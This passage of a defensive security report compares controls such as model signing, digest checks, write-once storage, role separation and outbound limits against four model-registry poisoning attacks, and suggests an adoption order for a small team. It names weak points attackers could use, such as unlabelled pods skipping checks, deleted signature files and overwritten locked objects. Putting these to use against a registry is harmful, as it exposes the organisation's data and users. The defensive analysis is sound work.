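An attacker who replaces model.pkl can also make a new manifest, sign it with their own key and upload a new model.sig. The digests will match and the signature will be mathematically valid, so the check works only if the bank has configured its servers to accept signatures only from signers it trusts.

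Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main tool that implements the format, explains that this is why verification has no default configuration. The user has to choose a method and specify whom to trust.

| Method | What the server needs to know | What an attacker could steal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key pair | The signer's public key | The private key |
| Certificate | Which certificate authority to trust | The private key, or control of the authority |
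| Sigstore | The signer's identity and login provider | The signer's login, or control of the job that signs |

An ordinary key pair is the simplest way to sign models. But anyone who copies the private key can sign models until the bank notices and replaces the public key on every server. The tool also works with hardware devices that hold the private key, which makes the key much harder to copy.

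With certificates, an authority confirms that a public key belongs to a particular signer, such as the bank's training team. The servers only need to trust the authority, so the team can change its key without updating every server, but it must still protect its private key.

Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job would use it:

1. The job proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority with a token from a login provider.
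2. The authority issues a certificate that names this identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The job signs the model.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, to which it can add entries but from which it can't remove them.

The server can verify the model long after the certificate has expired, because the log entry records the signing. In many attacks on registries, the attacker found a permanent key in a configuration file, but this method of signing doesn't use one.

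An insider who can use the company's signing identity can produce a valid signature, and the log only makes that signature visible. Sigstore therefore overstates the log's protection when it presents the log as a way to ensure that a rogue insider can't release models as if the company had signed them. Sigstore's documentation for the signing tool advises signers to watch the log for unexpected signatures. If nobody at the bank does this, the log will help investigators afterward but won't warn anyone.

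The bank may also not want its signing activity in a public log. It could run a private copy of Sigstore, which the tool supports, or use certificates. Kliukovkin notes that servers with no internet access need one of these options anyway, because checking a Sigstore signature normally requires contacting Sigstore's public services.

The signing tool's documentation, from October 2025, lists GitHub Actions, GitLab, Google Cloud and Buildkite as platforms whose automated jobs can sign under their own identity, but not AWS or Azure. A training job in AWS SageMaker might therefore need an ordinary key or have to hand its model to a GitLab job for signing. An attacker could change the model during that handover unless the training job also sent the model's digest by a separate route.

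### From a label to a started container

The signing tools don't make anyone check a signature before deployment. The Sigstore project has a separate program for this, the Model Validation Operator, which runs inside Kubernetes. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* gives the steps:

1. An administrator installs the operator and creates a ModelValidation resource. This is a configuration record with the location of the model, the location of its signature and the identity that should have signed it.
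2. A developer adds a label to the pod that will use the model.
3. When someone creates the pod, Kubernetes passes the request to the operator, which sees the label and finds the ModelValidation resource for that namespace.
4. The operator adds an init container to the pod. This is a container that has to finish successfully before the main one can start.
5. The init container opens the model's files and checks the signature and digests.
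6. If the check passes, the main container starts and loads the model. If it fails, the pod doesn't start.

A malicious model.pkl would fail at the fifth step, before any program had unpickled it.

When the operator's developers announced it, they described it as an early proof of concept, still in alpha. The model has to be on a storage volume that the pod can mount. Each namespace can have only one ModelValidation resource, so the bank might have to put credit-score and the branch model in separate namespaces if they had different locations or signers.

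The first of these storage limits is a problem for KServe, which downloads a model while the pod is starting. Kliukovkin writes that the operator has no information about KServe's storage addresses or its download process, and that it can't check a model against a specific digest.

The operator has since become part of Red Hat's commercial signing product. *Appendix A. Trusted Artifact Signer components and version numbers* lists operator version 1.1.1 in release 1.4. According to *Chapter 1. Introduction* to the release notes, signing and verifying models is still a "Technology Preview" in that release, while the equivalent control for container images is generally available. Red Hat advises customers in *Chapter 2. Technology previews* not to use such features in production.

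A later notice, Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:24483* (2026), published on June 8, announces general availability for the command-line tool that signs and verifies models, but doesn't cover the operator. The bank could use the released tool in its own startup script, but would have to write and maintain the part that stops a server from starting.

### Checks that a deployment can skip

The operator checks only pods with the right label. If a developer forgets the label, the pod starts without a check, and adding the label later has no effect until someone recreates the pod. An attacker who can create pods can leave out the label. Someone who can edit the ModelValidation resource could also replace the expected signer with an identity of their own.

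Sigstore's checker for container images has a similar default. According to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, it covers only namespaces that have opted in, but an administrator can make it cover every namespace that hasn't opted out. The second arrangement is safer because images are still checked if someone forgets to configure a namespace.

A team can get a similar result for models by adding a second tool. In the conference talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, Red Hat engineers Ayushi and Sharma (2026) combine the operator with Kyverno, a program that enforces general rules in Kubernetes. Kyverno blocks any workload that refers to an unsigned model.

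Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's download helper, which handles every model that KServe fetches from a bucket. A team would specify an expected digest, an expected signer or both, and choose one of two modes. In "enforce" mode, the server doesn't start unless the check succeeds. In "warn" mode, it starts anyway and reports the failure.

Enforce mode has to treat every error as a failure, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking program. Otherwise an attacker with write access to the bucket could delete model.sig and the server would load an unsigned model. This strictness also lets the same attacker stop new servers from starting by damaging the file. Kliukovkin accepts this drawback, and for credit-score it seems the right choice, since a delayed loan decision does less harm than a stolen applicant database. Warn mode gives no protection, and Kliukovkin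 intends it only for a limited period while a team moves its existing models over.

As of July 2026 this was a proposal under review, not a feature of KServe. The cost shouldn't be an obstacle. Kliukovkin measured how long it takes to compute digests for files of 14 GB and 140 GB:

| Method | Added time, 14 GB | Added time, 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the digest during the download | 0.05% | Less than 0.1% |
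| Read the file again after the download | 7.0% | 53.4% |

The second method is slow for very large models because the machine can't keep the whole file in memory and has to read it from disk again. These figures don't include the time to check the signature itself. Kliukovkin hasn't measured that, but it shouldn't take longer for a larger model.

Teams that package their models as container images can also use a KServe feature, written by Kliukovkin, that lets Kubernetes mount the image directly. The image's address appears in the pod's configuration and can include a digest, so existing image-checking tools could verify the image before the pod starts, though they currently need custom settings to find the address.

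More teams may make this change for speed than for security. In Kliukovkin's tests, starting another copy of a 140 GB model took 11.7 seconds on a machine that had already downloaded its image, compared with 40.7 minutes when loading from a bucket. The first download of the image took about twice as long as an ordinary download.

### Malicious and outdated models with valid signatures

An attacker who controls the bank's training job, as with the forged pipeline function in SageMaker, can make the job sign a malicious model under the job's usual identity. Every later check passes because the servers receive what the job produced.

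*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could otherwise alter it between the end of training and publication. The guide also recommends a second signature at publication. Neither signature helps if the attacker was already in control during training.

The guide cites the SolarWinds attack as an example of what can happen when signing keys leak, but the attack is better known for a problem closer to the bank's. The attackers inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building a software update, and the company then signed the update as usual.

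Provenance attestations can narrow this gap. CoSAI distinguishes a claim that a model has a certain digest from a claim that a certain process produced it from certain inputs. The second kind of claim would let the bank accept only models that its official pipeline had built from reviewed code. The servers would then reject a model that an attacker had signed on a laptop using a data scientist's phished login.

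CoSAI argues that attackers would have to compromise several systems to hide what they did, such as the one that produces the model and the one that signs claims about it. That is true only if the two systems are separate. If the training job can request a signature on any statement, an attacker who controls the job can get a false account of how it made the model signed. The attestation would be harder to falsify if a separate service observed the job and wrote it, though that service could also miss malicious code in a package that the job was supposed to use.

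OMS signatures don't yet include this kind of provenance. The Sigstore developers are working on it in a separate project, and CoSAI says support in the signing tool is planned for future releases.

An old model with a valid signature can also pass the signature check, so an attacker could replace version 7 of credit-score with a faulty version 5. Kliukovkin points out that a different model signed by the same team would pass too, so the attacker could replace credit-score's files with the branch model's.

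If the signed statement contains the model's name and version, the policy can require them to match, which stops both substitutions. The bank could also approve one exact set of files rather than only the registry entry. CoSAI describes how a signer can compute a single digest for a whole manifest. If the reviewer records that digest at approval and the serving container accepts only that digest, the container will reject version 5 even if its signature is valid.

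This makes aliases less convenient. Moving "production" to version 8 would no longer be enough to deploy it, because the servers would also need the new digest. The bank would have to keep the digest where people who can write to the bucket or move the alias can't change it, such as in a deployment configuration that needs its own review.

### When to check the files

CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again "just before loading the model from disk into memory". The second check matters because files can change on disk after the first.

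Both the operator and Kliukovkin's design for KServe check the model once, in an init container. The files then stay on a volume that other containers in the same pod may be able to reach. If only the main container restarts, Kubernetes doesn't run the init container again, so the server reloads the files without a new check. An attacker who gets into the pod could alter model.pkl after the check and wait for the main container to restart.

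Mounting the volume read-only in the main container would help. Kliukovkin's design does this, but the example configuration in Sigstore's announcement of the operator doesn't. Kliukovkin also mentions a newer, experimental mode of the operator that repeats the check while the pod runs. This mode could find an altered file that had been there for a while, but a server might load the file before the next check.

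*Sentry* moves the check later still, to when a model reaches GPU memory. It computes digests on the GPU to avoid the delay of computing them on a CPU, which took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a language model with over 1.6 billion parameters. The GPU version was up to 269 times as fast as a CPU baseline. It also works with systems that send a model straight from storage to the GPU.

This protects the weights well, but it would be too late to stop a malicious pickle, whose code runs before a program can move the weights to the GPU. For any format that can run code, the server has to check the file's bytes before loading them.

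### Signed weights and the compressed copies people run

Many people who run language models on their own machines use a quantized copy of the developer's released weights. A quantized copy stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits in less memory. Often someone other than the developer made the copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

The person who makes a converted copy of a model can sign it, but the signature shows only who made the copy, as Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. A dishonest publisher could sign an altered copy just as easily. To show that a copy is faithful, someone else has to repeat the conversion from the original weights and get exactly the same file.

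Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Two contained no usable model file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion to GGUF. A GGUF file can't hold all of this information, because the format has no place for details such as the compiler and processor type, which can change the result slightly. The publishers' descriptions didn't supply the missing details either.

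When Liu and Tsai repeated the conversions using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the most popular format they tried. After working out the missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on a common type of processor. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem. By comparison, the developers of the Linux distribution Debian can now rebuild over 96% of their packages exactly.

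A company can have the same problem with its own models. If the bank signed a language model after training and another team then quantized it for production, the signature would no longer match. The second team would have to sign the new files, ideally with an attestation that included the digest of the original. Ayushi and Sharma list quantized models among the cases where verification still fails, along with models that combine the original weights with a separately trained add-on.

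### How many models have signatures

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025. That commitment doesn't cover other publishers' models in the catalog. Users see a "Signed" badge, but they have to download the signature and run the check themselves.

NVIDIA also tells users to download the public certificate from NGC's own servers. An attacker who took over those servers could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and the check would still pass. The bank could avoid this by getting the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and keeping its own copy.

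OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signs each model during upload, using the identity of the publisher's Kaggle account. Publishers don't have to learn anything new, which removes a common reason for not signing. But Kaggle would also sign a model that an attacker had altered on the publisher's laptop before upload. *Case Study* calls the work an experiment and doesn't report that Kaggle made it available to everyone.

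IBM signs its Granite models and tells users which IBM identity to expect. It also calls the feature experimental and warns that updates may break it.

These examples show that large publishers can sign models, but not how common signing is. The best measurement covers an older method, signed commits, which show who changed a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. Only two verified organizations had any repositories with signed commits.

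Those signatures were also hard to check independently. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site to show whether a signature was valid. A user who did the same would have to trust Hugging Face, and signatures are supposed to remove that need.

Nobody appears to have published a similar count for OMS signatures or for models in private registries. Ayushi and Sharma, two engineers, said in June 2026 that teams "almost never" sign and verify AI models. This is their impression, not a measurement, and it doesn't separate signing from verifying, but it fits the unfinished state of the tools. Even a count of signed models wouldn't show how many servers refuse to load unsigned ones.

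## Which controls would have stopped each attack

Few teams can adopt every defense at once, and some defenses would do nothing against some attacks. This section compares defenses against four attacks: IBM's replacement of a model file in SageMaker, the MLflow flaw that let one user overwrite another's model, the Vertex AI flaw that diverted uploads, and the forging of SageMaker's integrity tags.

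### Write access to files that production trusts

In each attack, someone gained write access to a file that a production server would later load. The attacker didn't have to break into the server, because it fetched the malicious model in the normal way.

Each attacker got access in a different way. IBM's attacker had a leaked AWS key, and the MLflow attacker had an ordinary account on a server that skipped a permission check. On Vertex AI, the attacker owned the bucket. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026), an attacker needed two permissions to forge a SageMaker tag: one to write to the model's files and one to look up a record that contained the key for the tag.

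The attackers who targeted SageMaker and MLflow could change a file long after it was registered, but the Vertex AI attacker had to swap it before registration.

An attacker can also start earlier, by changing the training code. In another of IBM's scenarios, Hawkins used a stolen access token to edit a file in a training project's code repository. Automation then fetched the edited code and ran it on a SageMaker machine. As with the forged pipeline functions, digests and signatures don't help once an attacker controls training, so the ratings below don't apply to this kind of attack.

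### Seven controls against four attacks

In the table, "stops" means the attacker's code would not run, even if the attacker knew about the control and used all the access the source describes. "Limits" means the control would make the attack harder or reduce the damage. The ratings assume the team has set up each control correctly.

| Control | IBM's file replacement (SageMaker) | MLflow overwrite | Vertex AI diversion | Forged SageMaker tags |
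|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Limits | Stops | Does not help | Stops |
| Digest fixed in the deployment configuration | Stops | Stops | Stops, if computed before upload | Stops |
| Signature verified before loading | Stops | Stops | Stops, if made before upload | Stops |
| Formats or loaders that refuse code | Limits | Stops | Stops | Limits |
| Scanning | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
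| Separate roles for training and release | Limits | Limits | Does not help | Limits |
| Container isolation, with outbound limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |

Digests and signatures do best because they check the file itself, so it doesn't matter how the attacker got to it.

Refusing code is less effective on SageMaker because an attacker who can rewrite a model archive there might add a Python script like the one Aqua used, even if the model is in a safe format. On any platform, refusing code would still allow altered weights to load.

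A scanner can miss a malicious file, and a scan at approval can't catch a file that is replaced later. On Vertex AI, scanning the data scientist's own copy would find nothing, because that copy was never malicious.

The table leaves out software updates, which stop the MLflow and Vertex AI attacks completely. Updating the SageMaker SDK doesn't stop someone who can write to the bucket, because they can replace the new digest along with the model. IBM's attack used no software flaw, so there is nothing to patch.

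### Storage that refuses to overwrite a model

With *object versioning*, a storage service keeps a file's earlier contents when someone uploads a new file under the same name. After an attack like IBM's, the bank could use this to restore the real credit-score model. But until someone noticed the attack, new servers would load the attacker's file, because an ordinary request returns the latest version.

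SageMaker doesn't seem to let a team request an earlier version of a model's files. AWS's reference page for *S3ModelDataSource*, the setting that locates those files, lists a field for the S3 address and an optional one for the ETag, but none for an S3 version number. A contributor to re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer forum, was about 90% sure that SageMaker doesn't support version numbers and recommended giving each model its own file name.

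*Object locking* goes further and prevents anyone from changing or deleting a stored version for a set time. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that a lock on S3 protects one version of a file and doesn't prevent someone from adding a newer version under the same name. An attacker can therefore still replace a locked model, even though many people call this write-once storage. If the bank locked version 7's archive for a year, the attacker's upload would still succeed, and the servers would load the replacement even though the original was still intact in the bucket.

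To protect the name, the bank needs *conditional writes*. The uploading program adds a condition to its request that makes S3 refuse the upload if a file with that name already exists. An attacker would leave the condition out, so the bank also needs a bucket policy that rejects any upload without it. AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets* includes an example policy.

Other clouds handle locked files differently. The table combines AWS's pages with documentation from Google Cloud and Microsoft.

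| Storage setting | What happens if someone uploads a file under a locked model's name |
|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock alone | S3 accepts it as the latest version |
| S3 with required conditional writes | S3 refuses it while the name is in use |
| Google Cloud retention policy | Google refuses it until the retention period ends |
| Azure retention policy on a whole storage container | Azure refuses it |
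| Azure retention policy on individual versions | Azure accepts it as the latest version, according to Microsoft |

(An Azure storage container is a top-level folder and has nothing to do with serving containers.)

In IBM's second attack, Hawkins used a data scientist's login to overwrite a model stored in Azure. A retention policy on the whole storage container should have blocked that upload. But an Azure ML workspace keeps logs and scripts in the same storage account, and some of those files have to change, so the bank would need a separate container for models.

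Conditional writes don't stop an attacker who can delete files. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* explains that deleting a file in a bucket with versioning makes its name available again, so the attacker can delete the model and upload another under the same name. This is why write-once storage only limits IBM's attack. The AWS policy that Hawkins lists gives full control of S3, which includes deleting files and changing a bucket's rules. The attack would fail if the stolen key could only upload files.

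The overwrite flaw in MLflow let an attacker upload files but not delete them, so refusing overwrites would have stopped the attack. On S3, the bank would first have to test whether its MLflow server adds the required condition to uploads, because without it a policy against overwrites would block legitimate uploads too. An attacker could still add new files to a model's folder, which matters if the model comes with a code folder. A signature that covers the whole directory would detect the added files.

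A team that retrains often has to give every new model a new name. This may take no work, because SageMaker's training jobs add the job's name to the output location by default, according to the re:Post answer. The bigger problem is that once the policy is in place, S3 blocks all copy operations into the protected location.

Requiring conditional writes would break a common way of releasing models. Barking Iguana's *Governed Model Promotion on SageMaker*, a practice scenario for an AWS exam, starts with a team that retrains weekly. Someone reads the test results in Slack, then uses an S3 copy command to put the new model in the production folder. Under the requirement, that person would have to download the model and upload it again.

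Locked models also use up storage. If a team retrains a 500 MB model every night and locks each version for a year, the versions would take up about 180 GB, which is cheap to store. A 140 GB language model retrained weekly would take up over 7 TB. Hawkins advises deleting old models regularly, but the team couldn't do that until the locks expired.

S3 has two kinds of lock. In *compliance mode*, nobody can delete a locked version or shorten its lock, and the only way to remove the version early is to delete the AWS account. In *governance mode*, people with a special permission can override the lock. A team should start with governance mode, since a mistake in compliance mode could leave it paying for unwanted files for years. AWS's web console sends an override request by default in governance mode, so someone with the permission could delete a locked model without realizing it was locked.

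### Deploying an exact file instead of a label

With deployment by digest, the deployment configuration specifies the model's digest instead of an alias such as "production", and a new server won't load files that don't match the digest. An attacker then couldn't get code into production by moving the alias or replacing the file.

The bank has to keep the configuration somewhere the attacker can't write to. IBM's stolen key had full access to S3 but read-only access to SageMaker, so a digest in another S3 bucket would have been useless. A digest in the server's own container image or in a reviewed code repository would have worked.

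SageMaker unpacks a compressed model during deployment, so the bank's program might never receive the original archive. The digest should therefore cover the unpacked files, for example through a manifest that lists each one.

Weights & Biases already runs a similar check on some downloads. In a thread on its forum, *Digest mismatch error when trying to download model artifact from S3*, a user couldn't download a model because the file in S3 no longer matched the recorded digest. An engineer who overwrites an old model with a new one could cause the same error as an attacker who tampers with it, and a team that sees many of these errors may start to ignore them. Giving each model its own name avoids most of these errors.

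A team that retrains nightly and deploys by digest has to change its configuration 365 times a year. A program can make these changes, but it has to get the digest from the training job, not from the file in the bucket. Rolling back to an older model also takes longer, because an engineer has to change the configuration instead of moving a label.

### Packaging the model in a container image

A team can also put the model in a container image and deploy the image by its digest. Any change to the image produces a different digest, so an attacker can't alter the image and keep the same digest. The model then gets the same protection as the serving software, and the bank doesn't need its own program to check the files.

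This depends on deploying the image by its digest. Image registries also have tags, which are movable labels much like aliases. If the bank deploys "credit-score:latest", someone who can write to the image registry can move the tag to a malicious image.

Trend Micro's *Silent Sabotage* reports 8,817 supposedly private image registries that anyone on the internet could reach without logging in, 6,259 of which also let visitors upload images. These registries held all kinds of software, so the figures don't show how many contained models. Still, moving a model from a bucket to an image registry doesn't make it safe by itself. A server that requested an image by its exact digest would not have loaded a tampered one, even from one of these exposed registries.

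Packaging the model in a container image could also have prevented the Vertex AI attack. If the data scientist had built the image on the laptop and uploaded it directly to the bank's image registry, the SDK would have had no model files to send to the staging bucket.

Packaging the model in an image requires an extra build and upload after every training run. For a small scikit-learn model, this might take a minute or two, and the team can automate it. Each new version of a large language model creates another very large image, which is slow to download the first time. The build job also becomes a target, because whoever controls it decides what goes into the image.

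### Separate permissions for training and release

A single data scientist's login often carries permission to train, upload, approve and deploy a model, so an attacker who steals that login can put a poisoned model into production. Role separation divides these permissions between different identities.

In SageMaker, changing a version's approval status requires a separate request, according to AWS, so the bank could easily let the training job register new versions without letting it approve them. Barking Iguana's scenario similarly requires a named reviewer with a specific role to approve each version before deployment.

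But IBM's attacker never touched the approval status. Separating approval protects only the registry entry, so the bank has to separate write access to the files as well. It could use two buckets and three roles:

- The training role writes new models to a training bucket and registers them.
- The release role takes an approved model from there and puts it in a production bucket, where no other role can write.
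- The serving role can only read from the production bucket.

An attacker with a stolen training key could then no longer change version 7 after its release. They could still replace version 8 while it was waiting in the training bucket, and the release job would move the malicious file into production. The table therefore rates this control "limits" rather than "stops". The release job can prevent such a replacement from reaching production by checking each model against the digest that the training machine computed.

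The same arrangement would have limited the MLflow attack, as long as the MLflow server couldn't write to the production bucket. Dividing roles inside MLflow wouldn't have helped, because the flaw bypassed MLflow's permission checks. On Vertex AI, the data scientist was allowed to upload the model and did so correctly, so separate roles wouldn't have stopped the attack.

When a model is retrained every night, a reviewer who has to approve each nearly identical version will probably stop looking closely. For credit-score, the bank could approve nightly versions automatically if they pass their tests, and ask for a reviewer only when the training code or list of packages has changed. This works because most of what a person can usefully review is in the code, and a reviewer can learn very little from looking at a pickle file.

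In a very small team, one person may have to hold both the training and release roles. Separate credentials for each role still help, because someone who finds a training key left in a notebook can't use it to release a model. Hawkins recommends giving staff a separate account for machine learning systems, with a password management system for their credentials.

### Blocking outgoing connections

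An outbound network limit restricts where a server can connect. The credit-score container only has to answer requests and perhaps read from one database, so the bank can block all other connections.

A strict limit on outbound connections would have blocked both Hawkins's reverse shell and the connection Unit 42's code used to send out the stolen credential, but the malicious code would still have run.

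The attacker could still do harm from inside the container. Unit 42's code got its credential from the cloud metadata service, which a rule against internet connections may not cover. The code could use that credential with any cloud service the container is allowed to reach. If the rules allow all of S3, for example, malicious code could copy loan applications to a bucket the attacker owns. The bank should therefore allow connections only to its own buckets. It may not be able to set such rules for a container in Google's part of Vertex AI, and Unit 42 doesn't describe a way to do so.

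This control adds almost no work per retraining, because the rules stay the same when the model changes. Most of the work comes at the start, because some serving containers download packages or extra model files when they start up. Those containers would fail until the team built everything they download into the image. Building it in would also protect the bank against a changed dependency list.

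### Trusting the store, or trusting nothing in it

With these controls, a team can either secure the model store well enough to trust everything in it or treat every stored model as possibly tampered with.

MLflow supports both: its setting for refusing model code treats stored models as untrusted, while its exemption for Databricks trusts the store.

Trusting the store is much easier for data scientists. They can keep pickle, custom functions and MLflow's own model server, and the security work falls to the few people who run the store. Securing the store also protects against altered weights, which a safe file format doesn't do.

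All four attacks got past protections of this kind. MLflow's permission check was meant to keep users out of each other's files, but it had a gap. SageMaker's HMAC was meant to expose a changed model, but its key was readable. On Vertex AI, even a perfect store would have accepted the attacker's file and then protected it from changes. Securing a store also requires checking every user and every upload correctly, while a server that refuses code has to check only the files it loads.

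Treating models as untrusted may require teams to rewrite their serving programs, and some models have no safe format. It also doesn't prevent a model that loads safely from approving the wrong loans.

For load-time code execution, the evidence favors treating stored models as untrusted and using a safe format wherever one exists. A scikit-learn classifier like credit-score is a good candidate for such a format. For models that have to stay in pickle, the best substitute is checking the file against a digest from the training machine, which lets the server trust that exact file without trusting the rest of the store.

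CoSAI recommends that registries themselves verify signatures after a model is uploaded and before anyone downloads it. If the data scientist had signed the mortgage model on the laptop, a registry that did this could have rejected the swapped file before anyone deployed it. CoSAI also suggests that an organization's deployment policy could ban pickle, even for models with valid signatures.

### An order for a small team

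Suppose three people run credit-score and retrain it every Monday night, with no security specialist. They could adopt the controls in this order:

1. **Update MLflow and the cloud SDKs, and name a staging bucket.** This stops the known MLflow and Vertex AI attacks and should take less than a day. The team also has to rebuild any models that it made with an affected version of ModelBuilder.
2. **Separate the roles and block outgoing connections.** The table gives these controls no "stops", but they limit most of the attacks and add little work to each retraining. They also have to come before the digest check, which needs a configuration that a stolen training key can't change. Versioning is worth turning on at the same time, so that the team can restore a damaged model.
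3. **Check a digest before loading.** This stops all four attacks if the training machine computes the digest. It also catches altered weights.
4. **Switch to skops and refuse pickle.** With MLflow's new setting, the team needs its own serving program, and the digest check often needs one too. The team can save time by writing a single program that does both.
5. **Refuse overwrites in the production bucket.** With a digest check in place, an attacker can no longer run code by replacing the file, but can still stop new servers from starting. Refusing overwrites makes that harder.

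This team can add signatures later, even though the table rates them as highly as digests. With one training job and one model, a reviewed list of digests provides nearly the same protection without a private key to secure. Signatures become more useful when many teams share a registry, or when servers must accept new models without a configuration change for each one.

Scanning can also wait if the team loads only its own models, saved in the skops format. A team that downloads pickled models from public hubs should start scanning much earlier and open those files on an isolated machine.

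This order would be wrong for some teams. If a team's models have no safe format, the fourth step may be impossible, and isolation deserves more effort. A team that uses only a cloud provider's prebuilt serving containers may have nowhere to add a digest check, and would benefit more from refusing overwrites first or from packaging its models in images.

### Has anyone poisoned a company's internal registry?

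No public report appears to confirm that criminals have poisoned an organization's internal model registry. IBM's team poisoned the registries of clients who had hired them, and the other three attacks come from researchers and software makers.

MITRE's ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, is consistent with this. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalog, lists poisoning models as "demonstrated". Its entry *Publish Poisoned Models* lists publishing them in public places as "realized", which means attackers have done it in a real incident. The comparison is rough because the entry on poisoning is about changing a model's behavior and doesn't separate internal registries from other places.

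JFrog and ReversingLabs both found malicious models on Hugging Face, which shows that attackers know how to hide code in a model file. Doing this on a public site is much easier than changing a model inside a company, because anyone can open an account and upload a file. The victim of a public upload also has to choose to download a stranger's model, whereas a poisoned registry delivers the file to servers that are already set up to trust it.

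Attackers have broken into systems related to model registries. In August 2026, criminals exploited MLflow's webhook flaw and stole credentials that may have let them overwrite models. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes the ShadowRay attacks on Ray servers and a misconfiguration that exposed the code repositories of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. None of these accounts mentions a changed model in a registry. Trend Micro found image registries where strangers could have tampered with AI models, but that finding isn't evidence that anyone did.

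The lack of reported attacks on private registries is weak evidence that none have happened. On a public hub, security companies can download and scan every file, so outsiders find malicious models even when the victims don't. Only the company can inspect a private registry, and it may have no reason to look, because a poisoned model can keep producing normal scores. AWS also doesn't log changes to individual S3 files by default.

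A company that discovers an attack may never learn that a model was involved. An investigator might find a stolen credential and an unfamiliar outgoing connection, then revoke the credential and restart the server. Even a company that finds the malicious model may tell the public only that someone accessed its systems.

Suppose victims notice 1 in 20 poisoned registries, and 1 in 5 of those cases becomes public with enough detail to identify the method. Each attack then has a 1% chance of appearing in such a report, and the chance of seeing no such reports after 50 attacks is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Both rates are invented, but if the real rates are similar, dozens of attacks could easily have gone unreported.

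Thousands of attacks would be harder to hide, since at the same rates even 1,000 would leave less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of no reports. Attackers also often have a simpler option, because someone who steals an AWS key with full access to S3 can often copy the valuable data directly, without waiting for a server to load a model. Registry poisoning makes the most sense for an attacker whose key allows changing models but not reading the data, and who is willing to wait for the next deployment.
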